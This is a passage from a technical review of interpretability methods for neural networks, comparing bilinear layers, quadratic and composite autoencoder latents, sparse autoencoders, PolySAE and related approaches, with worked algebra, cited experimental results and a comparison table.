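In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to design adversarial masks, which are patterns that, when added to an image, make a network misread it as a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector directly would also activate the eigenvectors of other digits, because they overlap. They therefore calculated a pattern whose dot product with the chosen eigenvector is 1 and whose dot product with the others is 0. This required no training and no runs of the network. Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same pixel values in random order, and the network answered 3 more often. In a network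 trained without noise, masks confined to the edge of the image also worked. To find those edge pixels, however, the researchers had to check which pixels are active in fewer than 1% of images.

These results show that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers, which nobody has yet shown for the manifolds from bilinear autoencoders. But the networks are tiny, and their output directions have an obvious meaning.

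### Features in small language models

Most layers of a language model don't have such convenient output directions, because later layers process their outputs. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers and used the SAE latents as directions. They then analysed the layer using only weights, but the directions themselves depend on the data used to train the SAEs.

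Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In layer 4, one output latent responds to words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Another points in almost exactly the opposite direction and promotes words like "bad" and "hurt". The researchers traced the first to two groups of input latents, one that responds to negation words and one that promotes negative words. Neither group has much effect alone, but together they strongly activate the output latent. The layer therefore changes a prediction of "bad" to a prediction of "good" after a negation.

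This "and" is visible in the eigenvalues. The product of two projections onto perpendicular unit vectors has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The negation latent's matrix nearly fits this pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment latent on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation word is also present, the positive contribution dominates.

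An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output latent's true value, and 0.76 on tokens where the latent was active. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to only about 58% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors explain the main mechanism but leave out a lot. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example.

To see whether other latents are equally simple, they examined this small model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. They approximated each SAE latent by its strongest eigenvectors, in a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. With one eigenvector, the correlation between the approximation and the latent's actual activation averaged around 0.65. With two, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most latents. They included only tokens on which the latent was active, so these figures don't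 show whether the approximation stays near zero when the latent is inactive.

The result also depends on how long the SAE is trained. A separate experiment on the largest model used five wider SAEs, each trained for twice as long as the one before. From the shortest run to the longest, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Both papers on bilinear autoencoders used short training runs, so their latents might also fit the model's computations better after more training, even if the reconstruction error hardly changed.

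### What happens to a quadratic latent across layers

Suppose a latent measures yᵀWy on an activation y, and y = Mx for an earlier activation x. Substituting gives

yᵀWy = (Mx)ᵀW(Mx) = xᵀ(MᵀWM)x.

The latent is therefore also a quadratic form in x, with matrix MᵀWM. For example, if y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, the latent 3y₁² + 4y₁y₂ equals 7x₁² + 4x₁x₂. MᵀWM never has higher rank than W, so a latent that uses three directions of y uses at most three directions of x.

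A bilinear layer raises the degree. If each entry of y is a quadratic form xᵀBₐx, then

yᵀWy = Σₐ Σ_b Wₐ_b (xᵀBₐx)(xᵀB_bx),

which is a sum of products of four entries of x. With y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂, the same latent becomes 3x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂. Another bilinear layer would double the degree again. The number of coefficients a general polynomial of each degree needs follows from counting the possible products:

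| Bilinear layers between x and the latent | Degree in x | Coefficients for d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 524,800 |
| 1 | 4 | about 46 billion |
| 2 | 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

We can compute the latent without writing out these coefficients. A bilinear layer with 4,096 products has about 13 million weights in L, R and C, which together with W specify the quartic completely. This is a factored tensor, a large table stored as a few small matrices from which we can calculate any entry.

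The quartic is harder to summarize readably than a quadratic form. A quadratic form is given by a symmetric matrix and can always be written as a weighted sum of squares along perpendicular directions. A quartic form generally cannot be written as a weighted sum of fourth powers along such directions, because it has too many coefficients. Choosing 1,024 perpendicular directions and a weight for each takes 524,800 numbers, which is exactly how many independent entries the symmetric matrix has. The quartic has 46 billion independent coefficients, far more than those numbers can specify.

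Pearce and colleagues got round this in their workshop paper by decomposing one layer at a time. They split the matrix of an output direction in the second layer into eigenvectors, then used each eigenvector as an output direction of the first layer. This gives

Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(wᵢⱼ·x)²)²,

where λᵢ are the second layer's eigenvalues, and μᵢⱼ and wᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the first layer. The formula is exact, but with 300 units per layer it has 90,000 vectors wᵢⱼ for each digit. Since every layer multiplies the number by the width of the network, Pearce and colleagues doubt that the method will scale to large models without improvements.

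However, many branches may be unimportant. In their two-layer digit classifier, each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines found in a 6, while the negative branch responded to vague 6-like shapes. They suggest that the network combines the two branches to reject digits that only roughly resemble a 6.

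Transformer blocks add a further complication, because they add their output to their input. If b(x) is the output of a bilinear layer and y = x + b(x), then

yᵀWy = xᵀWx + 2xᵀWb(x) + b(x)ᵀWb(x).

The three terms have degrees 2, 3 and 4. The degree-3 term changes sign when x does, so the latent no longer has the same value at x and −x.

### What stands in the way in ordinary transformers

**Normalization.** Transformers usually rescale an activation before each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides x by a multiple of its length and then multiplies each entry by a trained number. The multiplication is a linear map, so we can include it in M. The division only rescales a single quadratic form and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. In a block with y = x + b(x), however, only the input to b is rescaled. This divides the middle term above by ‖x‖² and the last one by ‖x‖⁴, up to constants. The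 sum is no longer a polynomial, but we can still calculate it if we know ‖x‖ for each token.

Attention lets a token collect information from other tokens, and the attention pattern sets how much comes from each. Once the pattern is fixed, this step is linear. Sharkey used this to write out a one-layer transformer with a bilinear layer, sorting its terms by whether each of the two factors comes directly from the current token or through attention. But the pattern depends on the text through the softmax function, which involves exponentials. His expression takes the patterns as given, so it explains what happens on a given text but not why the model attends where it does.

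According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the TensorLens method represents an entire standard transformer, including normalization and attention, as one fourth-order tensor. This tensor changes with the input, so it can't replace an analysis based only on weights.

With a SwiGLU gate, the product (l·x)(r·x) becomes Swish(l·x)(r·x), where Swish(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For large positive t, Swish(t) is almost equal to t, so the unit behaves like a bilinear one. For large negative t, Swish(t) is almost zero. Near zero, Swish(t) expands as t/2 + t²/4 plus higher-order terms, so the unit computes a quadratic term, a cubic term and further terms of higher degree. Because the unit's behavior changes with t, no single matrix describes it on all inputs.

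### Removing the gates

Fine-tuning can remove a gate from an existing model. A more general form of Swish has a parameter β:

Swish(t) = t/(1 + e^(−βt)).

Setting β = 1 gives the usual gate, and setting β = 0 gives t/2, which makes the gated unit bilinear. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues applied this to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They either set β to 0 immediately or lowered it gradually while training on about 105 million tokens, and both runs reached the same loss.

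The later paper controls for the effect of training on new text. Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens, trained for another 280 million, and compared the result with a copy of TinyLlama trained on the same amount of text without changing β. The bilinear version's loss was about 0.05 higher, and the gap was still shrinking. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the bilinear version's perplexity was about 5% higher. The conversion took 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the 3 trillion used in TinyLlama's original training. But it produces a different model, so an explanation of the bilinear version may not apply to the original. The conversion also leaves softmax attention and normalization in place.

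Alternatively, researchers can train a bilinear model from the start. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of layer in a small transformer trained on children's stories. ReGLU is a gated linear unit with a ReLU as its gate.

| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared because the bilinear layers ran faster, though Pearce and colleagues note that better-optimized code could change this.

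*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on larger models that also replaced softmax attention. The language models had 500 million parameters and were trained on web text. The version without softmax attention and gates needed about 4% more batches of data to match the standard model's loss. The author gives several caveats and estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. This is encouraging for an architecture designed to be easier to analyse, but 500 million parameters is small by current standards, and models with similar losses may have different abilities.

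Good performance doesn't solve the problem of growing degree, either. A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* mentions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran similar experiments in 2022. According to a reply, Redwood seems to have split ordinary networks into terms of different degrees, and doing the same to a tensor transformer would also fail because the number of terms grows exponentially.

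### Deep tensor models

Deep tensor models are networks designed so that researchers can analyse all layers together in factored form. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) builds one, called a χ-net, by stacking bilinear layers. Without a constant input, three such layers could compute only terms of degree 8. Appending a 1 to the input allows every degree up to 8, which helps because real problems often depend on low-degree terms.

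The paper also introduces an algorithm, ODT, that looks for the hidden directions that matter to the network as a whole. Its name stands for three steps:

1. **Orthogonalization** works from the input to the output. It rewrites each layer so that its outputs correspond to perpendicular patterns of length 1, and moves the remaining factor into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
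2. **Diagonalization** works back from the output. For each layer, it calculates a table of how strongly the rest of the network depends on each pair of hidden directions. The eigenvectors of this table are the new hidden directions, and the eigenvalues rank them.
3. **Truncation** removes the directions with the lowest rank.

The test used a three-layer network, 256 units wide, that reads digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. About 70% of the hidden dimensions could be removed without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Analysing each layer separately would have missed this. By one continuous measure of dimension, the four connections between the network's parts used 83, 166, 101 and 229 dimensions when analysed separately, but only 2, 3, 13 and 6 when ODT was applied to the whole network.

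However, this network is a weak test of whether researchers can understand high-degree terms. In its first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the weights' norm, so these layers were almost linear and most of the quadratic computation happened in the third. A network with only one bilinear layer reached 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret.

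The χ-net paper's abstract claims that χ-nets are as accurate as ordinary networks, but in the paper's own comparison they were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. The paper bounds how much truncation changes the network's combined tensor, but leaves a bound on the loss to future work. A small change to the tensor could still matter on the inputs that occur in practice.

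ODT's running time grows with the fourth power of the network's width and its memory use with the third, and the authors expect memory to be the main limit. A layer of width 1,024 would need a table of about 1.1 billion entries, which is feasible, but one of width 4,096 would need 69 billion entries, or about 275 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The χ-net also has no attention. Its normalization divides by an average length instead of rescaling each input separately as RMSNorm does, so the authors could merge it into the weights after training.

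A more recent paper, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), covers the theory behind this approach but contains no experiments. It argues that explanations of a network's parts should combine into an explanation of the whole, and that we should prefer the shortest of equally faithful explanations. The worked example is a small network that classifies animals and their colours. Describing the network as one block of weights takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as a shared part and two output parts takes 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour computations reduces this to 1,744.

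They also point out that simplifying each component separately misses patterns that span several components. The same objection applies to dictionaries trained on one layer at a time. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using tensor networks to optimize explanations automatically, but leave this to future work. They acknowledge that a shorter description isn't necessarily easier for a person to understand.

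### Linking autoencoders across layers

In their 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis suggested future work on linear maps between the latents of autoencoders at different layers, to trace how a deep network builds its features. The reconstruction, similarity and manifold experiments in both bilinear autoencoder papers study one layer at a time.

The algebra for a single bilinear layer is simple. (The calculations from here on are independent of the papers.) If an autoencoder approximates xxᵀ by z₁W₁ + … + zₖWₖ, and the layer computes xᵀQx along an output direction, then

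xᵀQx = ⟨Q, xxᵀ⟩ ≈ z₁⟨Q, W₁⟩ + … + zₖ⟨Q, Wₖ⟩.

Each latent therefore has a fixed weight, ⟨Q, Wᵢ⟩, which we can calculate without data. The worked example from the section on training had the input (1, 2) and two latents, each with the value 4, whose matrices have the rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, ½), (½, ½). For the output 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂, their weights are 0 and 2, so the estimate is 8, but the true value is 11. The missing 3 comes from x₁², which neither latent includes.

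An SAE would need a weight for every pair of latents, which is about 34 million weights per output direction for a dictionary of 8,192 latents. A bilinear autoencoder of the same size needs only 8,192. But almost none of its latents are exactly zero, so nearly all 8,192 terms contribute on every token, whereas an SAE with 32 active latents has at most 528 nonzero terms. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the reconstruction. With a relative error of 0.14, the lowest that Dooms and Gauderis reported, the estimate could be wrong by up to 37% of ‖Q‖‖x‖², the largest value that any matrix with the same norm as Q could give on the activation x.

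This approach would also limit the growth in degree. If every layer output is approximately linear in the earlier latents, a quadratic latent of those outputs can be approximated by a quadratic in the earlier latents instead of a quartic in x. Repeating this at each layer would keep the degree at two, but reconstruction errors would accumulate.

The residual connection prevents this from working with the current autoencoders. The middle term, 2xᵀWb(x), changes sign when x does, but the earlier latents have the same values for x and −x, so no function of them can recover the term's sign. Attention causes a related problem because a later latent can depend on products of two different tokens' activations, while each autoencoder reconstructs only the products within one token.

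Appending a constant to the activations could solve both problems. The autoencoder would then also estimate x as a linear function of its latents. Substituting this estimate would make x + b(x) approximately linear in the latents too, and would turn products between tokens into products of their latents. The attention pattern would still have to come from running the model.

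## How do quadratic latents compare with other ways past linear features?

Quadratic latents are one of several ways to represent concepts that span more than one direction. Researchers have also changed the encoder of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), grouped its latents after training, added products of latents to its decoder, and arranged latents in trees or subspaces. Both bilinear papers compare their methods only with a TopK SAE, so a comparison with the other methods has to rely on theory and on experiments with different models.

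### What each encoder can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's encoder limits which concepts the SAE can find. The encoder applies a linear map and then moves the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. For a ReLU encoder, this set contains all vectors without negative entries. A TopK encoder further limits the set to vectors with at most k nonzero entries. A ReLU latent is active on a half-space, which suits concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, so its active region is a union of cones. This suits concepts that differ in direction, but fixing k means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

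Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and some farther out. No flat boundary could separate the close clusters from the rest. The best latents of a ReLU SAE reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a close one. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space occupied subspaces of 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

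They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of prototypes wᵢ, or points in activation space:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₖ‖²).

Sparsemax finds the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1, which usually makes many entries exactly zero. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster.

SpaDE isn't a quadratic encoder, although its formula contains squared distances. The squared distance between x and wᵢ equals ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖², and the term ‖x‖² is the same for all latents. Adding the same number to every input of sparsemax leaves its output unchanged, so ‖x‖² has no effect, and the remaining terms are linear or constant in x. SpaDE can enclose a cluster by surrounding it with several flat boundaries.

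A bilinear latent would have trouble with the close clusters. With a positive threshold, a latent that is active at one point is also active at every point farther out in the same direction, because doubling x multiplies the latent's value by four. With a negative threshold, its receptive field contains the origin. The constant coordinate discussed earlier would solve this.

These results cover only mutually exclusive concepts. The real networks in the study were an image model and a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. Activations in a large language model usually contain several concepts at once, and it is unclear whether distance to a prototype would still separate them.

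### Do larger dictionaries help?

If an SAE covers a manifold with many latents, a larger dictionary may not solve the problem. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled how training distributes N latents among features. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β).

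If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)),

because most additional latents go towards reducing the loss on common manifolds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

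The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, ReLU SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off, and β was about 0.05. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because features in real models vary in strength. They say it is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

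Michaud and colleagues are also unsure about α. They estimate from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope SAEs that it could be 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as −(1 + α), and the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74. This would put α between −0.43 and −0.26, a range in which additional latents keep capturing new features for any positive β. Another estimate, from the scaling laws of language models, gives 0.07 to 0.34. Neither method measures the frequencies of the features themselves, and they leave the question open.

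Quadratic latents are less able to divide up a simple manifold. On a circle around the origin, every quadratic form in the circle's plane has the value

a + b cos(2θ − φ)

for some constants a, b and φ. Unless it is constant, this value lies above the midpoint of its range on exactly half of the circle. A ReLU latent with a suitable bias can respond to an arc of a few degrees. A bilinear autoencoder therefore cannot assign dozens of latents to ever smaller arcs of such a circle, but it also cannot have a latent for one narrow arc when a researcher wants one. Curves that bend through more dimensions allow narrower responses.

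### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for an SAE to capture a manifold. The paper models an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, each of which lies in its own low-dimensional flat subspace. By this definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the subspace has dimensions.

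They prove that capture is possible if the reconstruction error is low, the group's directions span the subspace, and all directions in the dictionary are close enough to perpendicular. For a subspace of k dimensions, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions. The theorem assumes an ideal method of choosing the active latents, so a trained encoder may do worse.

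An SAE can fail to capture a manifold through shattering, where different latents cover different regions and few are active together, or through dilution, where the active latents overlap but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on 48 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four latents were active. Fewer active latents led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

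The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens and between 64 and 256 active latents. They studied only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance of the manifold. The explained variance kept rising even when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

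Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations from the average for one value of a concept towards the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's token probabilities changed smoothly. This supports the claim that the model uses these regions, but not that the points in between mean anything. Gupta and colleagues interpret the weekdays as seven separate states, and a model with such states could also shift gradually from one day's answer to the next.

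Dooms and colleagues present composite latents as a direct answer to Bhalla and colleagues' call for methods that treat geometric objects as basic units. They also credit Bhalla and colleagues with the explanation that SAEs tile manifolds because adding two linear latents only gives another half-space. But Bhalla and colleagues attribute the tiling mainly to the SAE's loss, which rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so nothing forces the SAE to reuse the same group of latents once a manifold has more latents than dimensions.

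A composite latent represents a subspace as one unit, which solves part of the problem. But capture also requires reconstructing every point, and for a circle around the origin this takes three quadratic latents. The bilinear loss doesn't reward keeping those three together either. Neither bilinear paper reports the capture test, so we don't know whether quadratic latents dilute manifolds less than linear ones do.

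### Keeping the dictionary linear

A researcher can also accept that an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents and look for the groups afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but this can miss latents that represent perpendicular axes of the same plane or distant parts of the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

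exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum covers all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after accounting for all the others. Latents that capture a manifold have positive values of J with one another, and latents that shatter it have negative ones, so a large value of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

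On nine latents from three known manifolds, this measure and a simpler one based on how often latents are active together separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not known about, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. They still call grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept, which blurs the statistics. Grouping also requires data and a lot of computation. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs of latents, whereas the matrix C of a bilinear autoencoder lists each composite latent's atoms directly.

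Groups are only one reason to use a linear dictionary. An SAE also has the advantages described earlier: most latents are exactly zero on any token, opposite directions stay distinct, one steering direction works for every activation, and researchers can put the reconstruction back into the model. Public dictionaries, benchmarks and code already exist for SAEs.

Steering is the weakest of these advantages for curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that changing one latent can push an activation off the manifold instead of along it. To stay on the manifold, a researcher would first have to identify the group of latents that represents the concept, then change several of them in a coordinated way.

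Changing the training objective can reduce fragmentation while keeping latents linear. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) does this for image models, where an SAE often explains neighbouring patches of the same object with different latents. The modified SAE splits each patch's latent values into a smooth part, which should be similar in neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2 activations, its latents matched whole regions more closely, but the reconstruction lost some fine spatial detail. The paper addresses fragmentation across an image rather than across the values of a concept, so its results only suggest that a similar change could help with manifolds.

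### A linear encoder with a polynomial decoder

A bilinear autoencoder multiplies projections of the activation to compute its latents. *PolySAE*, by Koromilas and colleagues, reverses the order, computing sparse linear latents first and multiplying them in the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

Here z ⊗ z contains the products of all pairs of latents, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z those of all triples. The matrices A, B and Γ assign an output direction to each latent, pair and triple, and the trained numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the pair and triple terms.

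With 16,384 latents, B would need 268 million columns. PolySAE avoids storing them by compressing z with a matrix U that has orthonormal columns. In practice, 64 of the compressed numbers are enough for the products. The decoder squares them for the quadratic term, cubes them for the cubic one, and multiplies the results by small output matrices. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of trained weights.

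To see what the squares do, suppose two latents have the values a and b, and one compressed number is (a + b)/√2. Its square is

½a² + ab + ½b²,

which contains the product ab but is also positive when only one latent is active. The decoder can isolate the product by subtracting the square of (a − b)/√2, much as a composite latent represents a cross term with two atoms of opposite sign.

The squared terms could also let a single PolySAE latent reconstruct a curve, though the experiments do not explore this. If only that latent is active, with the value z, the reconstruction is b + zp + z²q + z³r for fixed vectors p, q and r. As z grows, this traces a curve, while an SAE latent traces a straight line. The PolySAE latent's encoder would still detect only what a linear latent detects.

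Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models, with three ways of making the latents sparse and 64 active latents per token. In the main test, probing, they chose one latent for each classification task and measured how well it predicted labels such as a text's language or a review's sentiment. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over six datasets and the three sparsity methods.

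| Language model | SAE | PolySAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about eight points, but it is smallest on the largest model. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three, even though its decoder can represent anything an SAE's can. When PolySAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, the language model's loss was nearly the same as with an SAE's. The benefit therefore seems to be in what the linear latents learn to represent.

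The products may not cause this benefit, because PolySAE also changes how the linear part is trained by passing the linear term through the same matrix U. The architectural ablation on GPT-2 compares three polynomial decoders, which score 75.0 to 77.9. A decoder with the same U but no products would show how much the quadratic and cubic terms contribute.

Koromilas and colleagues argue that the products represent meaning beyond word co-occurrence. For example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" interact in text about Starbucks. Across pairs of latents, the strength of the quadratic interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pair was active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. The comparison is uneven, since covariance is calculated from joint activity and interaction strength from weights. The low correlation could also come from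 strong weights for pairs that are rarely active together.

A language model rated how well 70,000 of the interacting pairs matched the combined concept, and gave 12% a score above 0.9. The rate for random pairs would show how demanding this test is. The researchers also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE's directions worked better than SAE directions for 21 of them. But they added the two latents' linear directions, not the direction that B assigns to the pair, so the result is evidence for PolySAE's linear latents and only weak evidence about its quadratic terms.

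### Hierarchies and subspaces

Other methods build relationships between latents into the dictionary. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reduce absorption in synthetic data where a specific feature occurs only when a general one does. Absorption was one reason to look beyond standard SAEs, so Matryoshka SAEs are an alternative to bilinear autoencoders that doesn't use curved features.

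The autoencoder in *Digging Deeper* (2026) arranges its latents in a two-level tree. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary, and the latents in it can contribute only while their parent is active. A parent could represent weekdays in general while its children represent the position on the circle. Together they would detect the whole concept and encode information about the exact value, which one quadratic latent cannot do.

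However, *Tree SAE* (Cao and Thai, 2026) shows that many pairs of latents unrelated in meaning satisfy the usual parent-child condition, which is that the child is active only when the parent is. Cao and Thai add a condition on how the two latents reconstruct activations, and report that the resulting SAE learns hierarchical pairs much better than existing SAEs while remaining competitive on several benchmarks.

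Composite latents also group atoms, but not into a tree. An atom can belong to several latents, and it doesn't depend on a parent. Dooms and colleagues compare the bilinear autoencoder with a method by Luo and colleagues that learns features and parent-child links together. The bilinear autoencoder needs no extra loss term for the grouping, because the limit on C determines it.

Block-sparse featurizers, which assign several dimensions to each feature, are probably the closest alternative. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a feature's subspace, then a composite latent with equal positive eigenvalues computes ‖Vᵀx‖², up to a constant factor. A block-sparse featurizer can also keep the coordinates Vᵀx, which include the sign and give the position on a circle. It can then rebuild x as a sum of vectors from a few subspaces, with all other subspaces at exactly zero.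 However, it needs several numbers to describe each active feature, and some way to choose how many.

A quadratic latent can compare directions, as in x₁² − x₂² or x₁x₂, which the length of a projection onto a single subspace cannot express. If most interpretable latents turn out to have eigenvalues of one sign, block methods would offer nearly the same description with fewer drawbacks. The choice is less clear if many have mixed signs.

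### Could the method create the structure it finds?

A flexible enough method can find almost anything in a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then changes a variable and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

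Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The proof requires conditions they consider reasonable, such as that every layer retains all information about the input. It shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one.

Their experiments show that training often can. In one task, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned to do this. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task almost perfectly to the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even when its weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

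This result does not apply directly to bilinear autoencoders, which learn from activations with no algorithm or labels to match. A quadratic form is also much simpler than an eight-layer network. In 1,024 dimensions, a general quadratic form has 524,800 free coefficients, one of rank 32 has 32,272, and one of rank 3 has 3,069. A composite latent has even less freedom because it shares its atoms with other latents. Dooms and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues as a reason to prefer such restricted functions.

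Low rank does not remove the problem, though. Another task in the same study begins by checking whether two four-dimensional vectors u and v are equal. Suppose an activation simply contains both vectors side by side. The quadratic form

‖u − v‖²

has a rank of only 4, and it is zero exactly when they are equal. A quadratic latent could therefore detect equality even if the network had never compared the vectors. No single linear latent can do this, because u − v is equally likely to point in either direction when the vectors differ.

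The model could still easily compute what a latent like this describes, since a gated layer can form similar products in one step, but the latent doesn't show that the model does so. The danger is smaller with low-rank quadratic latents than with an arbitrary nonlinear map, but larger than with a linear one, so the random-weight controls and activation edits described earlier are still necessary.

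### The options side by side

The compute needed for training differs more among quadratic dictionaries than the earlier count of multiplications for zᵀKz suggests, because the autoencoder also has to build K at each step. The table gives an independent count for activations with 1,024 entries, 8,192 latents and 8,192 tokens per step. It includes the latents' values and the reconstruction or its error, but not the gradients. The figure for composite latents applies only if the software skips the zeros in C, which is possible only after pruning. Before pruning, composite latents need as much compute as unrestricted ones. The atomic figure is based on 8,192 products.

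| | Linear SAE | Polynomial decoder (PolySAE) | Atomic quadratic | Composite quadratic | Unrestricted quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes one latent detects | half-spaces, or cones with TopK | same as a linear SAE, but the decoder can trace curves | both outer sides of a slab; hyperbolic regions if l and r differ | regions bounded by ellipsoids or hyperboloids, in few dimensions | same shapes, in up to all 1,024 dimensions |
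| Sign of x | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Exactly zero latents | most | most | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Analysis from weights | directions; sums before the ReLU only | directions and the strength of interactions | exact, including sums | exact, including sums, with few directions to inspect | exact, but usually too many directions to inspect |
| Multiplications per token in training | 17 million | about 18 million, plus a step that keeps U's columns perpendicular | about 100 million | about 170 million | about 700 million |
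| Evidence | many models, dictionaries with millions of latents, and tests that edit activations | one paper; models up to 2 billion parameters; better probing, similar reconstruction | two papers by largely the same group; small models; highest error of the three quadratic kinds | mainly one paper; small models; readable plots, no tests that edit activations | one paper; small models; lowest error on xxᵀ, mostly full rank |
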